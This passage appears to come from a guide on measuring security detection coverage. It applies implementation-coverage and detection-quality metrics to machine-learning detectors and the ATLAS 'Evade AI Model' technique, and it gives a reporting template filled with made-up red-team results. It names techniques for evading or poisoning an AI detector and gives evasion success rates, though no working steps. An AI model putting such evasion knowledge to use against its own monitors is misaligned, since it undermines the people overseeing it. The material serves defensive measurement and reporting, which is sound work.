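- **Implementation coverage** is the number of known, distinct ways of carrying out a technique that the rules can detect. If there are eight ways and the rules detect two, coverage is 2/8.
- **Detection quality** combines robustness, or how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid, with precision, or how well the signal separates malicious activity from normal activity.

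The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has built a calculator that works out both measures from the text of Sigma rules. In a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, the Center found that high technique coverage can hide gaps on both.

These measures are much more informative than a heatmap, but they have limits. A score of 2/8 gives every method equal weight, although attackers may use one of the eight almost all the time. The list also leaves out methods that nobody has catalogued. The calculator takes its robustness and precision values from a standard scoring table, so its "precision" is a rating, not the measured share of flags that are correct.

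The Center designed the measures for hand-written rules, but the idea also suits a machine-learning detector and the ATLAS matrix. For the Evade AI Model technique, an operator could list the distinct methods testers tried, with the number of attempts and the success rate for each, instead of marking the technique as covered. The false-positive rate would replace the precision rating.

### A reporting template

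A short report can give monitoring and red-team results without merging them into one score. The example below uses the detector from the imaginary day, with made-up red-team results.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and threshold | Version 14, threshold 0.80, the same for all results below |
| Miss rate | 10% of live harmful items (95% interval 5% to 14%) |
| Sampling design | All flagged items, plus about 46,000 unflagged items drawn at random from three score bands |
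| False-positive rate | 1% of live harmless items |
| Age of labels | Reviewers finished 10 days after the items arrived; they will check for corrections after 90 days |
| Red-team result | 10 of 20 goals reached within 100 attempts each, by testers who saw only verdicts |
| Techniques tested | Manual Modification (three methods), Create Proxy AI Model (one stand-in) |
| Techniques not tested | Training Data Poisoning, attacks spread over several items |
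| Changes since the exercise | One retraining; saved attacks rerun, adaptive tests not yet repeated |

The interval for the miss rate comes from the stratified sample described earlier, which put the number of misses between 50 and 150, against 900 confirmed catches. If an operator has no figure for one of these entries, the report should mark it "not measured", because readers could easily take a missing row to mean there was no problem.
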